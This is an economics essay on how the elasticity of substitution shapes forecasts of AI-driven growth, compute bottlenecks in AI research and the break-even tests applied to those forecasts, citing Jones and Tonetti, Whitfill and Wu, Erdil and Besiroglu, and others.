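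Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection how fast people improve at their tasks, and this value matters about as much as the elasticity, σ. Assuming no improvement fits the historical accounts equally well, but it lowers Φ to about 0.8 and long-run growth to about 4 per cent, the same effect as lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.1.

The explosion can take decades even after the economy crosses the threshold. Under Jones and Tonetti's rule of thumb, income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1) × g) years, where g here is the initial growth rate of income per person. This gives 23 years for the computer calibration. The full model takes about 40 years because firms must first automate the remaining weak links.

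### Objections to the pace and the bottlenecks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey calls the model a reasonable way to measure the effects of past automation but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects fast growth from AI. Coey was responding to the January draft, which had no computer calibration, but most of the objections also apply to the March version.

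One objection is that the model spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, whereas inventors have strong reasons to concentrate on the bottlenecks. The incentive is large, because people do about a fifth of the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's data and receive 58 per cent of the income. But firms have had a similar incentive since 1950, and the measured automation rate, which already reflects any efforts to remove bottlenecks, stayed between 1.6 and 1.9 per cent a year. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes inventors better at removing bottlenecks than they used to be.

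Coey makes a similar claim about research itself. AI may help scientists combine earlier work, which would raise ϕ, and direct their effort better, which would raise λ. This is probably the most damaging objection to the long-run results. In the exact formula for the private business calibration, raising ϕ from −2 to −1.85 is enough to push Φ past 1, and raising it to −1 would make Φ about 1.4. The effect on the next few decades would be much weaker. Even with a Φ of 1.4, the rule of thumb puts the explosion about 120 years away if initial growth is 2 per cent.

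Coey also argues that the model cannot represent AI that improves itself, because the model has only one stock of ideas, in which ideas about AI count the same as any others. A second stock for AI ideas, with its own research function, could grow much faster than the economy. Jones and Tonetti's computer calibration imitates the result of such a process, with machines improving quickly everywhere, but does not model the cause.

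The essay also suggests adding digital workers as a third way of doing each task, with their own rate of investment. This would change the model less than it seems to, because machines and people are already perfect substitutes within a task, and Jones and Tonetti show that a new procedure for a task has the same effect as a better machine. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they improved or multiplied faster than the capital already in the model, or could do tasks that it cannot.

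Coey's last objection concerns tasks that people and machines do together. Jones and Tonetti assume that computers do not make people better at the tasks they do by themselves. If AI makes people more productive at the bottleneck tasks, human labour could improve faster than the model assumes. In the approximate formula, each extra half a percentage point of yearly improvement adds about 0.17 to Φ. Coey concedes that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build.

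The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak at a conference called Manifest, objects that Jones's projections are too slow. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. But that scenario also passes 30 per cent before 2050. In Jones's May slides, income per person rises from 3.2 times its old trend in 2040 to 23.5 times in 2050, so growth averages more than 20 per cent a year over that decade. Because it starts the decade at 13 per cent, it must pass 30 per cent before the end. The main disagreement is over whether the fast scenario is the likely one.

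Bayesian Investor thinks so because AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, from systems that learn one task to systems whose learning carries over to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. They do find that automation in software has sped up substantially over time, which fits this argument, but the rate for private business has slowed slightly since 2000. The blogger also cites the evaluation organisation METR's finding that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks, and claims that this pattern will extend to physical work, with general-purpose robots matching a typical human worker around the end of this decade.

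The forecast depends on the step from screen work to physical work, which is the weakest in the argument. For people to do only 1 per cent of tasks by the end of 2030, compared with 19 per cent in 2023, firms would have to automate about a third of the remaining human tasks every year. The rate in the computer industry averaged about 4 per cent. If firms did automate that fast, the choice of σ would hardly matter, since any value in the literature would produce enormous growth. Bayesian Investor is therefore right to argue about the automation rate and robots instead of the elasticity. The blogger still expects weak links after 2030, but mainly ones that have little to do with human labour, such as energy supply.

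Jones and Tonetti disagree with this picture mainly about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Their examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades include looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. Jones argues in his essay that growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. In the May talk he illustrated how long this takes with self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored races for them.

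Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) defends the same view with the history of computers. Someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing power would become might well have expected most workers to be obsolete by now, yet growth stayed at 2 per cent. This is good evidence that fast progress in one kind of machine need not bring fast growth, but it is weaker evidence about machines that can take over the remaining tasks too, because no computer of the past fifty years could do that.

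Some accounts overstate the dispute. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, contrasts Jones and Tonetti with newer work by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. But growth can also explode this way in Jones and Tonetti's own computer calibration. They regard their two calibrations as extremes and expect the real transition to mix them, though they do not say in what proportion. Jones told an audience in May that he expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

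## Applying the same elasticity to AI research

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress concern one small industry, AI research, rather than the whole economy. In these forecasts, AI takes over the work of improving AI. Better software then lets developers run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software again. But researchers also need chips for experiments, and nobody can build a data centre in a few weeks. If AI did all the thinking in AI research while the computing power for experiments stayed fixed, progress might speed up enormously or hardly at all.

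The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Studies of past automation did not measure this elasticity, so a modeller who uses their estimates assumes that computing power substitutes for researchers as readily as factory equipment did for workers.

Developers use compute to train a model, to run it (which includes running AI researchers) and to carry out experiments, often by training many smaller models. The dispute is about experiments, which take up most of the compute used for research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10 per cent.

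### The ceiling on research speed

Researchers at Epoch AI first made the compute-bottleneck argument informally. It combines experimental compute K and research labour L in a CES function:

R = (s × K^ρ + (1 − s) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, and L counts human and AI researchers together. R, L and compute all equal 1 at the start, when compute's share of research spending is s. If ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, research effort can't rise above s^(1/ρ), however large L becomes.

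The argument uses the capital–labour range behind GATE, a ρ of about −1.2 to −0.15, as a first guess for how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. With ρ at −0.5 and compute at half of spending, adding labour alone can multiply research effort by at most 0.5^(−2), or 4. Ten times as much labour multiplies it by 2.3, and a hundred times as much by 3.3. Even with millions of AI researchers, a laboratory would then do research at most four times as fast as before.

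| Compute's share of research spending | Ceiling, ρ = −1.2 | Ceiling, ρ = −0.5 | Ceiling, ρ = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 11 | about 3,100 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 4 | about 100 |
| 59% | 1.6 | 2.9 | 34 |

Each input's share matters almost as much as ρ, and modellers borrow it too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because American statistics show that labour receives about 70 per cent of all R&D spending, leaving 30 per cent for everything else. The paper multiplies the inputs together, which sets σ to 1 and removes the ceiling. AI laboratories spend differently. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which gives a compute share of 59 per cent. With ρ at −0.5, using this 59 per cent instead of the national 30 per cent lowers the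 ceiling from 11 to 2.9.

The ceiling applies to research effort, and progress may rise by less than effort does. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that ways of coordinating many researchers, such as Anthropic's teams of AI agents, may matter much more if the supply of AI researchers grows extremely quickly. Duplication and harder-to-find ideas would limit progress even if σ were high, so a modeller should not lower σ to represent them.

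### Davidson's objections to the borrowed range

In a 2025 post, Davidson questioned whether the range from economic studies applies to research, partly because the studies cover much smaller changes than AI would bring.

If compute and labour each receive half of spending, doubling labour while compute stays fixed multiplies research effort by 1.41 when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 and by 1.37 when σ is two thirds. Few datasets could distinguish these results. But as labour keeps growing, effort rises without limit when σ is 1, while it can't exceed 4 times its starting level when σ is two thirds.

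Sceptics can answer that this kind of error could make the estimate too high or too low. Substitution could become harder as compute gets scarcer, because the value of some ideas only becomes clear in a large training run. Jones and Tonetti's reasoning also supports the sceptics. Thinking and experimenting are different tasks, so if capital–labour estimates are upper limits on the task elasticity, the borrowed range is too high. Davidson's point therefore weakens the case for a ceiling of 4 in particular, but gives no reason to expect a higher one.

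He also argues that research methods can adapt when compute is scarce. Laboratories could run smaller experiments, design them more carefully or get more out of old results. The borrowed numbers already include some of this adaptation, since Knoblach and colleagues' range describes the long run, when firms have had time to change their methods.

The evidence from AI itself is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that training algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If improvements work mainly at large scale, better algorithms will eventually stop helping a developer whose compute is fixed. But progress at small scale may have been slower partly because developers had little reason to look for it while their compute was growing, and the paper suggests that they might find more small-scale improvements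 if it stopped growing.

Davidson's remaining reason is that very capable researchers may learn more from each experiment. If they learn twice as much from the same compute, this in effect doubles K, which doubles the ceiling whatever ρ is, from 4 to 8 in the example. Working faster only raises L, so its effect is still limited by the ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent this gain with a multiplier. If researchers can predict how a full-size model will behave from a test a thousand times smaller, they can run a thousand times as many useful tests. The multiplier changes the conditions for runaway progress only if it keeps rising as AI improves.

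Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing what to do next. In an assessment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at research decisions 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. Anthropic was testing its own model, and the test doesn't measure how much compute the better decisions save. Davidson's argument about capable researchers is probably the most important of the three, since it could raise the ceiling without any change in ρ, but it is the hardest to check against past automation.

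### When progress runs away

Whitfill and Wu ask when algorithms would improve explosively with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. They start from an AI that can replace any researcher, and write the yearly improvement in the quality of algorithms, A, as

yearly improvement in A = θ × A^ϕ × R^λ

where θ is a constant. The equation has the same form as Jones and Tonetti's equation for ideas. A low ϕ means that improvements get harder to find, and a λ below 1 means that parallel researchers duplicate work. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more AI researchers, so L grows with A.

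If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress explodes only if ϕ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a ϕ above 1 fairly implausible, because an unchanged team of humans could then cause an explosion without AI. When σ is above 1, progress explodes if ϕ + λ exceeds 1. When σ is exactly 1, the condition is ϕ + (1 − s)λ > 1, so a larger compute share s makes an explosion less likely.

Even a σ above 1 may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, which puts ϕ + λ at about 1, the threshold. If σ is 1 and compute receives half of spending, progress falls below the threshold on the same evidence.

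These conditions assume that better algorithms produce more AI researchers but no more experiments. If better algorithms also reduced the compute needed for every experiment at the same rate, K and L would both grow in proportion to A, and so would research effort. The condition would then be ϕ + λ > 1 for any σ. Complementarity would matter only if one input grew more slowly than the other.

If developers test ideas on models of a fixed capability, each experiment needs less compute as algorithms improve. If they test on models close to the largest they can train, better algorithms make those models more capable but don't let the laboratory run more experiments. A modeller who puts a low σ into a research function should therefore also decide which kind of experiment it describes.

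### Estimates from the laboratories' own spending

Whitfill and Wu also made the first direct estimate of σ between research compute and labour. They collected yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They report 27 observations, though the years they list for each company add up to 25. They estimated σ as economists do for factories, from how the laboratories' compute per researcher varied with wages relative to the rental price of chips.

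The estimate of σ depends on which input is paired with researchers. When the input is compute itself, σ is 2.58, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes. When it is the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

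The difference comes from model size. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories responded by using far more of it per person. But the largest models grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. Even so, the laboratories in the data did not run fewer of these experiments.

| Data or method | σ, compute | σ, full-scale experiments |
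|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, the estimate for compute falls to 0.89, which is below 1 but within about one standard error of it. The conclusion that compute and researchers are substitutes therefore depends on how one measures the price of a chip, so Whitfill and Wu are not quite right that the results are qualitatively similar in every test.

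The estimate for full-scale experiments has a worse problem. Nobody outside the laboratories knew how much compute went into research, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The regression estimates how research compute per employee responds to prices while holding training compute constant. Because research compute is always a third of training compute, only the number of employees can respond. The −0.10 means that headcount rose by 0.10 per cent when wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, which is almost no evidence about whether researchers can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong because they in effect assume a constant number of full-scale experiments.

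The same assumption affects the estimate of 2.58, which really measures how training compute per employee responded to prices. Companies scaled up training for reasons that had little to do with wages, including the discovery that larger models perform better. The ratio of a third also conflicts with the estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute, which would make research compute nine times that of the final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not change the estimate of σ, but a shift in the true ratio over the decade could change it a great deal.

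Technological change complicates this estimate, as it does in studies of factories. If better algorithms made each chip more useful for research, the effective price of compute fell faster than its rental price. If this unmeasured improvement was as large as the measured change in relative prices, the true σ would be (2.58 + 1)/(1 + 1), or about 1.8. No improvement of this kind could bring σ below 1, so it would weaken the finding but not reverse it.

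The other data are also rough. Headcounts include sales and office staff, and most wages outside DeepMind come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as equally good, so they cannot test Davidson's point about very capable ones. I would give neither 2.58 nor −0.10 much weight as a replacement for the borrowed range. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and list no other direct estimate of σ for this pair.

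### How complements weaken the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a σ by asking how strong the feedback is today. In their model, AI progress accelerates without extra chips or people if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1. The second is the increase in AI capabilities from better algorithms, about 6.5 on their scale. The third, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, would then have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

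Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Staff at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

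The paper's own formulas suggest that 9 per cent is too high. Estimates from 2023 imply that one extra point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort is this gain multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running those AI researchers. That share would have to be at least 30 per cent for the effect to reach 9 per cent, and at least half for it to reach 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues have no data on the share but assume it is still low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months, so any such calculation will soon be out of date.

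The elasticity σ determines what happens once the feedback loop passes the threshold. If compute and labour are complements, labour's share of spending shrinks as AI makes labour abundant, and each further gain in capability speeds up research less. With ρ at −0.5 and equal shares at the start, labour's share falls from 50 to 24 per cent when research labour grows tenfold, and to 9 per cent when it grows a hundredfold. A feedback loop that started at twice the threshold strength would drop below the threshold once labour had grown ninefold, when research would be only 2.25 times as fast as at the start. With σ at 1, labour's share would stay at 50 per cent and the loop would keep its strength.

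Complementarity can also arise within the software. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts" that end when the other process becomes the bottleneck.

In one experiment they cite, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many programmers have already optimised. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. This supports the sceptics' view that more AI labour soon runs out of easy gains. It is weaker evidence about σ, because the agents' budget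 paid for both thinking and experiments, and their results come from a single run.

In a METR (2026) research note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a fair reading of the evidence, since the only direct estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1.

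### Research as a set of tasks

Modellers also use σ for another pair of research inputs, two cognitive tasks such as writing code and choosing what to test. The Full Takeoff Model does this, as does *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which uses GATE's value of 0.61. In that paper's model, AI progress keeps accelerating if AI takes over research tasks fast enough and its running costs fall fast enough.

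The value of σ affects only the condition on taking over tasks. That condition requires a return above 1. The return is 3.45 at the paper's central values and would still be about 1.35 with σ at zero. Complementary research tasks therefore do not prevent runaway progress in this model if AI keeps taking them over quickly. But the paper leaves out experimental compute, so its finding that both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations applies only if experiments never become the bottleneck. Taking the 0.61 as evidence about compute bottlenecks would confuse the two elasticities.

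Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a broader definition of machines, which includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. His model combines research tasks with a CES function whose exponent is negative. He shows that a small percentage improvement in machines speeds up research by that percentage multiplied by machines' share of research spending. If machines account for 40 per cent of the budget, making them 10 per cent better speeds up research by about 4 per cent.

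His laboratories have a fixed budget instead of a fixed stock of machines, so if AI made research labour almost free, a laboratory could spend its former payroll on chips. With ρ at −0.5 and equal shares at the start, it could buy twice as much compute, and the ceiling would rise from 4 to 8. One laboratory could do this more easily than all of them at once, since chip factories take years to build. The fixed-compute ceiling therefore better suits a forecast for the next few months, and the fixed-budget ceiling a forecast for several years.

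The kind of research matters as well. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, notes that new drugs and chips need physical tests, while AI can repeat almost every stage of software development thousands of times on a computer. This is good reason to expect weaker bottlenecks in ordinary software than in drug discovery, but the argument is less convincing for AI research, where testing a new idea may require an expensive training run. A modeller who borrows σ from software in general would miss this difference.

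### Measuring σ inside a laboratory

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could measure substitution directly by randomly varying how much labour and experimental compute research teams receive. They recognise that this would be expensive and propose using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

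The question about doubling both inputs lets an analyst distinguish duplicated work from a low σ. In a CES function like the one above, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, so any shortfall in progress reflects duplicated work.

Doubling is too small a change to answer the other two questions, though. If the inputs have equal shares, a manager would have to tell a gain of 41 per cent (a σ of 1) from one of 37 per cent (a σ of two thirds). With ten times as many researchers, the multiples would be 3.2 for a σ of 1, 2.3 for two thirds and 1.8 for a half. Human managers have little experience of such an increase, but laboratories can test it with AI agents. They could give some teams ten times as many agents as others, keep each team's experimental compute the same, and compare how much the teams improve the same model.

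## Testing how much a conclusion depends on the elasticity

Until someone measures the task elasticity directly, modellers must choose among published values from about 0.3 to 0.87. Some conclusions hold throughout that range, while others reverse within it. A modeller can tell whether a conclusion holds throughout by solving for the elasticity at which it fails.

The test needs a quantitative conclusion. The claim that AI will transform the economy is compatible with any σ, but the claim that automating half of all tasks will at least triple output holds only if σ is above some threshold. The modeller solves for that threshold, holding the rest of the model fixed, and compares it with the published estimates of σ. If the threshold is below all of them, the conclusion holds under every estimate. If it is above all of them, studies of past automation do not support the conclusion. If it falls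 among them, the conclusion depends on which study the modeller picked.

### The ceiling on output

For partial automation, the break-even σ follows from a short formula. Suppose people keep a fraction f of all tasks, with one unit of labour on each, and AI does unlimited amounts of the rest. As in the earlier example with a third of all tasks, the automated tasks drop out of the CES sum, which falls from 1 to f. Raising it to the power 1/ρ, which equals −σ/(1 − σ), gives the largest possible multiple of the original output:

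ceiling with labour fixed = f^(−σ/(1 − σ))

If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling is 1/f times higher, as in the takeoff models:

ceiling with workers moving = f^(−1/(1 − σ))

The table gives the ceiling with labour fixed. The 0.45 and 0.87 columns use the two ends of Knoblach and colleagues' range, and the 0.61 column uses GATE's default.

| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.45 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.87 |
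|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.9 | 103 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4 | 8.4 | 10,700 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 6.6 | 10 | 35 | 4.9 million |

A sceptic can therefore cite the lower end of one published range to argue that automating half of all tasks would add at most 80 per cent to output, while an optimist can cite the upper end of the same range to argue for a hundredfold increase.

Solving the first formula for σ gives the break-even value for any multiple M:

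break-even σ with labour fixed = ln M / (ln M + ln(1/f))

If workers stay in their original tasks, tripling output by automating half of all tasks needs a σ of 0.61, almost exactly GATE's default. If they move to the tasks that aren't automated, the required σ is 1 − ln(1/f)/ln M, where f is the share of tasks not automated and M is the factor by which output rises. This gives 0.37, which is below Knoblach and colleagues' range but above the 0.3 that Gechert and colleagues recommend. Anyone who claims that automating half of all tasks would triple output therefore has to defend an assumption about whether workers move, as well as a value of σ.

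The right-hand column also exaggerates what any real AI could do, because it is calculated with a literally unlimited supply of AI. If people keep a tenth of the tasks and AI does a thousand times the original amount of each other task, output rises about 330-fold at a σ of 0.87, far short of 4.9 million. If AI does only ten times the original amount, output rises 7.6-fold. At a σ of 0.45, the corresponding multiples are 6.6 and 4.6. The choice between the two ends of the range therefore matters much less when AI is only ten times as plentiful as the labour it replaces. For any σ above about 0.6, a modeller should report a result with a finite supply of AI beside the ceiling.

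### Level effects and explosive growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether partial automation could produce explosive growth, using the version of the ceiling in which workers move. They define explosive growth as world output at least 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year, so even a one-off rise in output would qualify if it happened fast enough.

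Their main example leaves a tenth of tasks to people and sets ρ at −1 (a σ of 0.5), which makes output 100 times as large. With the same share of tasks, their formula multiplies output by 66 at the lower end of Knoblach and colleagues' range for σ and by 49 million at the upper end. They conclude that only a ρ below about −2 (a σ below a third) would prevent massive increases in output, and that such values are perhaps lower than economists consider plausible.

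That conclusion looks weaker now, because the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use corresponds to a ρ of −2.33. But output in this example still rises 27-fold with a σ of 0.3, and it would rise tenfold even with σ at zero, because ten times as many people would work on each remaining task. A low elasticity can prevent a massive increase only if people keep far more than a tenth of the tasks, or if the displaced workers do not move to the remaining tasks.

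Growth of 30 per cent a year for ten years multiplies output by about 14. The table shows the break-even σ, the value at which automation alone could achieve that if AI does unlimited amounts of every automated task by the end of the decade.

| Tasks left to people | Break-even σ, workers move | Break-even σ, workers stay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.79 |

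If a tenth of tasks are left and workers move to them, the conclusion holds at every estimate in the literature. With a quarter left, it holds for most of Knoblach and colleagues' range but fails at 0.3. With half left, it holds only near the top of that range. If the same automation took twenty years instead of ten, the break-even value in the first row would rise from 0.12 to 0.56, because output would have to grow 190-fold to sustain the same growth rate.

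Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge most of this. They say they have no good information about f and see no obvious reason within this argument why it should be below 25 per cent. They also concede that the increase could take too long to count as explosive, and that assuming unlimited AI overstates the result when ρ and f are close to zero. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, which would hardly add to the human workforce. They therefore consider level effects a less robust argument than their two others, which assume that AI can replace people throughout the economy. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and advise against high confidence in either direction.

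### Cost shares instead of task counts

Nobody can look up the fraction of tasks that AI might take over, but national accounts record what the economy spends on different kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti therefore restate the ceiling in cost shares. In a competitive economy with a CES function, a group of tasks makes up the same share of the sum inside the brackets as it does of total spending. If the group's share is s and its output becomes unlimited, its term vanishes, the sum falls from 1 to 1 − s, and output rises by a factor of

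(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. Unlimited software would raise GDP by 0.7 per cent if σ is 0.25, 2 per cent if it is 0.5 and 6 per cent if it is 0.75. For a small share s, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ). The conclusion that unlimited software alone would do little for GDP passes the break-even test fairly well. A gain of 10 per cent would need a σ of 0.83, and a σ of 0.87 would give only about 14 per cent.

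The 2 per cent share is less certain than the formula because it covers an industry that includes publishers and leaves out programmers who work for banks or carmakers. Doubling the share would roughly double the gain at any of these values of σ.

The larger example is one in which AI supplies unlimited cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti note that about two thirds of GDP goes to labour and suppose that AI automates half of that, or a third of GDP. Output then rises by a factor of 1.14, 1.5 or 3.38 at the same three values of σ. At 0.87 it would rise by a factor of 15, so this conclusion depends heavily on σ, unlike the one about software.

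These figures hold every other input fixed. If all the displaced cognitive workers took up the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, labour on those tasks would double, and the three factors would become 1.39, 2 and 4.7. Few accountants could quickly become electricians, so the figures without reallocation are better for forecasting the first few years, but they are too low for a longer period.

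The estimated gain from automation can depend heavily on whether it is calculated from task counts or cost shares. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines did 81 per cent of tasks in American private business in 2023 but accounted for only 42 per cent of income. If machines could do unlimited amounts of the tasks they already do, then with σ at 0.3 output would double under the task-count formula but rise by 26 per cent under the cost-share formula. The task-count formula gives a larger gain because it starts from an economy that does every task in equal amounts. In the actual economy, machines already do their tasks in abundance, so GDP already includes much of that gain.

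Counting tasks overstates what better machines could add in tasks already automated, but understates what AI could add in tasks people still do. Half of the tasks people still do make up under 10 per cent of all tasks but 29 per cent of spending, because human tasks have become expensive relative to automated ones. Unlimited output of that half raises GDP by 4 per cent under the count formula and by 16 per cent under the cost-share formula.

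Cost shares are better for describing today's economy, while task counts are better for checking the code of a model that starts with equal amounts of every task. A cost share is valid only at the prices that produced it, so a modeller can't reuse the same 2 per cent after a decade of falling software prices.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use expenditure shares as the task weights in their model. They set σ at 0.5, a value that goes back to Humlum's estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below to above one. Charles Jones, one of the authors, uses 0.3 in his paper with Tonetti.

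In the model of Korinek and colleagues, σ governs substitution between AI and human work on the same task as well as between different tasks. A contract that AI reviews and a contract that a person reviews are separate items in the CES function, so plenty of one kind of review cannot make up for a lack of the other. In most of the models discussed so far, a machine and a person substitute perfectly within a task, so a break-even σ from one of those models does not carry over to this one. In the paper's most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is 32 per cent higher than without AI. Because the two robustness sections vary the supply of capital and the rigidity of wages but not σ, a reader who prefers a σ of 0.3 cannot tell how much of the 32 per cent would remain.

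### A forecast that the elasticity decides

Epoch AI's analysis of remote work shows how much a forecast can depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Epoch AI used the language model GPT-4o to sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do about 34 per cent of them remotely. It then multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 to represent AI, and assumed that half of the displaced people moved to other work. American GDP about doubled with σ at 0.5 and grew more than tenfold with σ at 10. Epoch AI considers the larger increase more likely.

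In the break-even test, GDP grows tenfold with unlimited remote labour only if σ is at least 0.83. The required σ rises to about 0.96 with a thousand times as many remote workers, and to about 1.34 with a hundred times as many. The forecast therefore requires a σ close to or above 1, while doubling GDP requires only about 0.53. At Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, GDP would rise by about half.

One of Epoch AI's two reasons for a high value comes from the pandemic, which sent about a third of American workers home in 2020. GDP fell by about 9 per cent, less than many economists had expected, and a CES function that Epoch AI fitted to such data gave a σ of 12.9. Epoch AI warns against relying on that number and mentions the more natural explanation, that people could already do much of their work from home. A doctor who sees patients by video is still doing the same task, so the episode is weak evidence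 about whether plenty of remote work could make up for a shortage of nurses or builders.

One meta-analysis puts the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers at about 4 after correcting for publication bias. Many of these studies estimate the inverse, 1/σ, which the bias inflates, so the correction raises σ. But the two groups' tasks overlap, which pushes the estimate above the task elasticity. The pessimistic value of 0.5 comes from studies of substitution between food and other goods, which Epoch AI regards as about the hardest pair to substitute. Automating a third of tasks could still double GDP at that value, so large gains don't depend on the optimistic scenario, though a tenfold gain does.

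### Gains, losses and dates

The gain from partial automation depends heavily on σ, and more so as automation proceeds. With labour fixed, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 lifts the ceiling on the gain from 1.3 to 2.9 when people still do half of all tasks, and from 7 to about 1,200 when they do only 1 per cent. An error in a borrowed elasticity therefore distorts forecasts most when the economy is almost fully automated.

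A lower σ reduces the gains from AI but increases the losses from damage. Jones points out that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even though they slow its benefits, since damage to one link can cause large losses. His example is someone who uses a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Suppose an attack cuts a group of tasks worth 2 per cent of spending to a tenth of its normal amount, and nothing else has time to adjust. By the same CES arithmetic, output falls by about 7 per cent if σ is 0.75, 15 per cent if it is 0.5, and 50 per cent if it is 0.3. An analyst who forecasts both growth and harm should therefore not call a σ of 0.3 conservative, because it lowers the forecast of growth but raises the forecast of harm.

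The date at which growth speeds up depends only partly on σ. Suppose firms automate a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, workers move to the tasks not yet automated, and machines do unlimited amounts of each automated task. The ceiling on output then grows at x/(1 − σ) a year. If x is 1.7 per cent, the historical rate, the ceiling doubles in 29 years when σ is 0.3, 20 years when it is 0.5 and 16 years when it is 0.61. Raising x to 4 per cent, the average for the computer industry, shortens the 29 years to 12. Uncertainty about how fast firms will automate therefore matters at least as much as the choice among the commonly used elasticities, though a σ of 0.87 would cut the doubling time to about 5 years at the historical rate.

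When a model has been fitted to past data, the modeller should refit it for each value of the elasticity σ before reading off the date it predicts. Changing σ alone is the wrong test, because a higher σ raises both the feedback measure Φ and the estimate of how fast machines have improved.

### When every task is automated

Once machines can do every task, f is zero and σ no longer limits output, but σ might still affect whether the economy reaches that point. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) study this question in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, doing a task produces data that make machines better at it. The returns to data diminish, and they diminish faster when the parameter η, which lies between 0 and 1, is lower. If σ is at most 1/η, machines eventually do practically everything.

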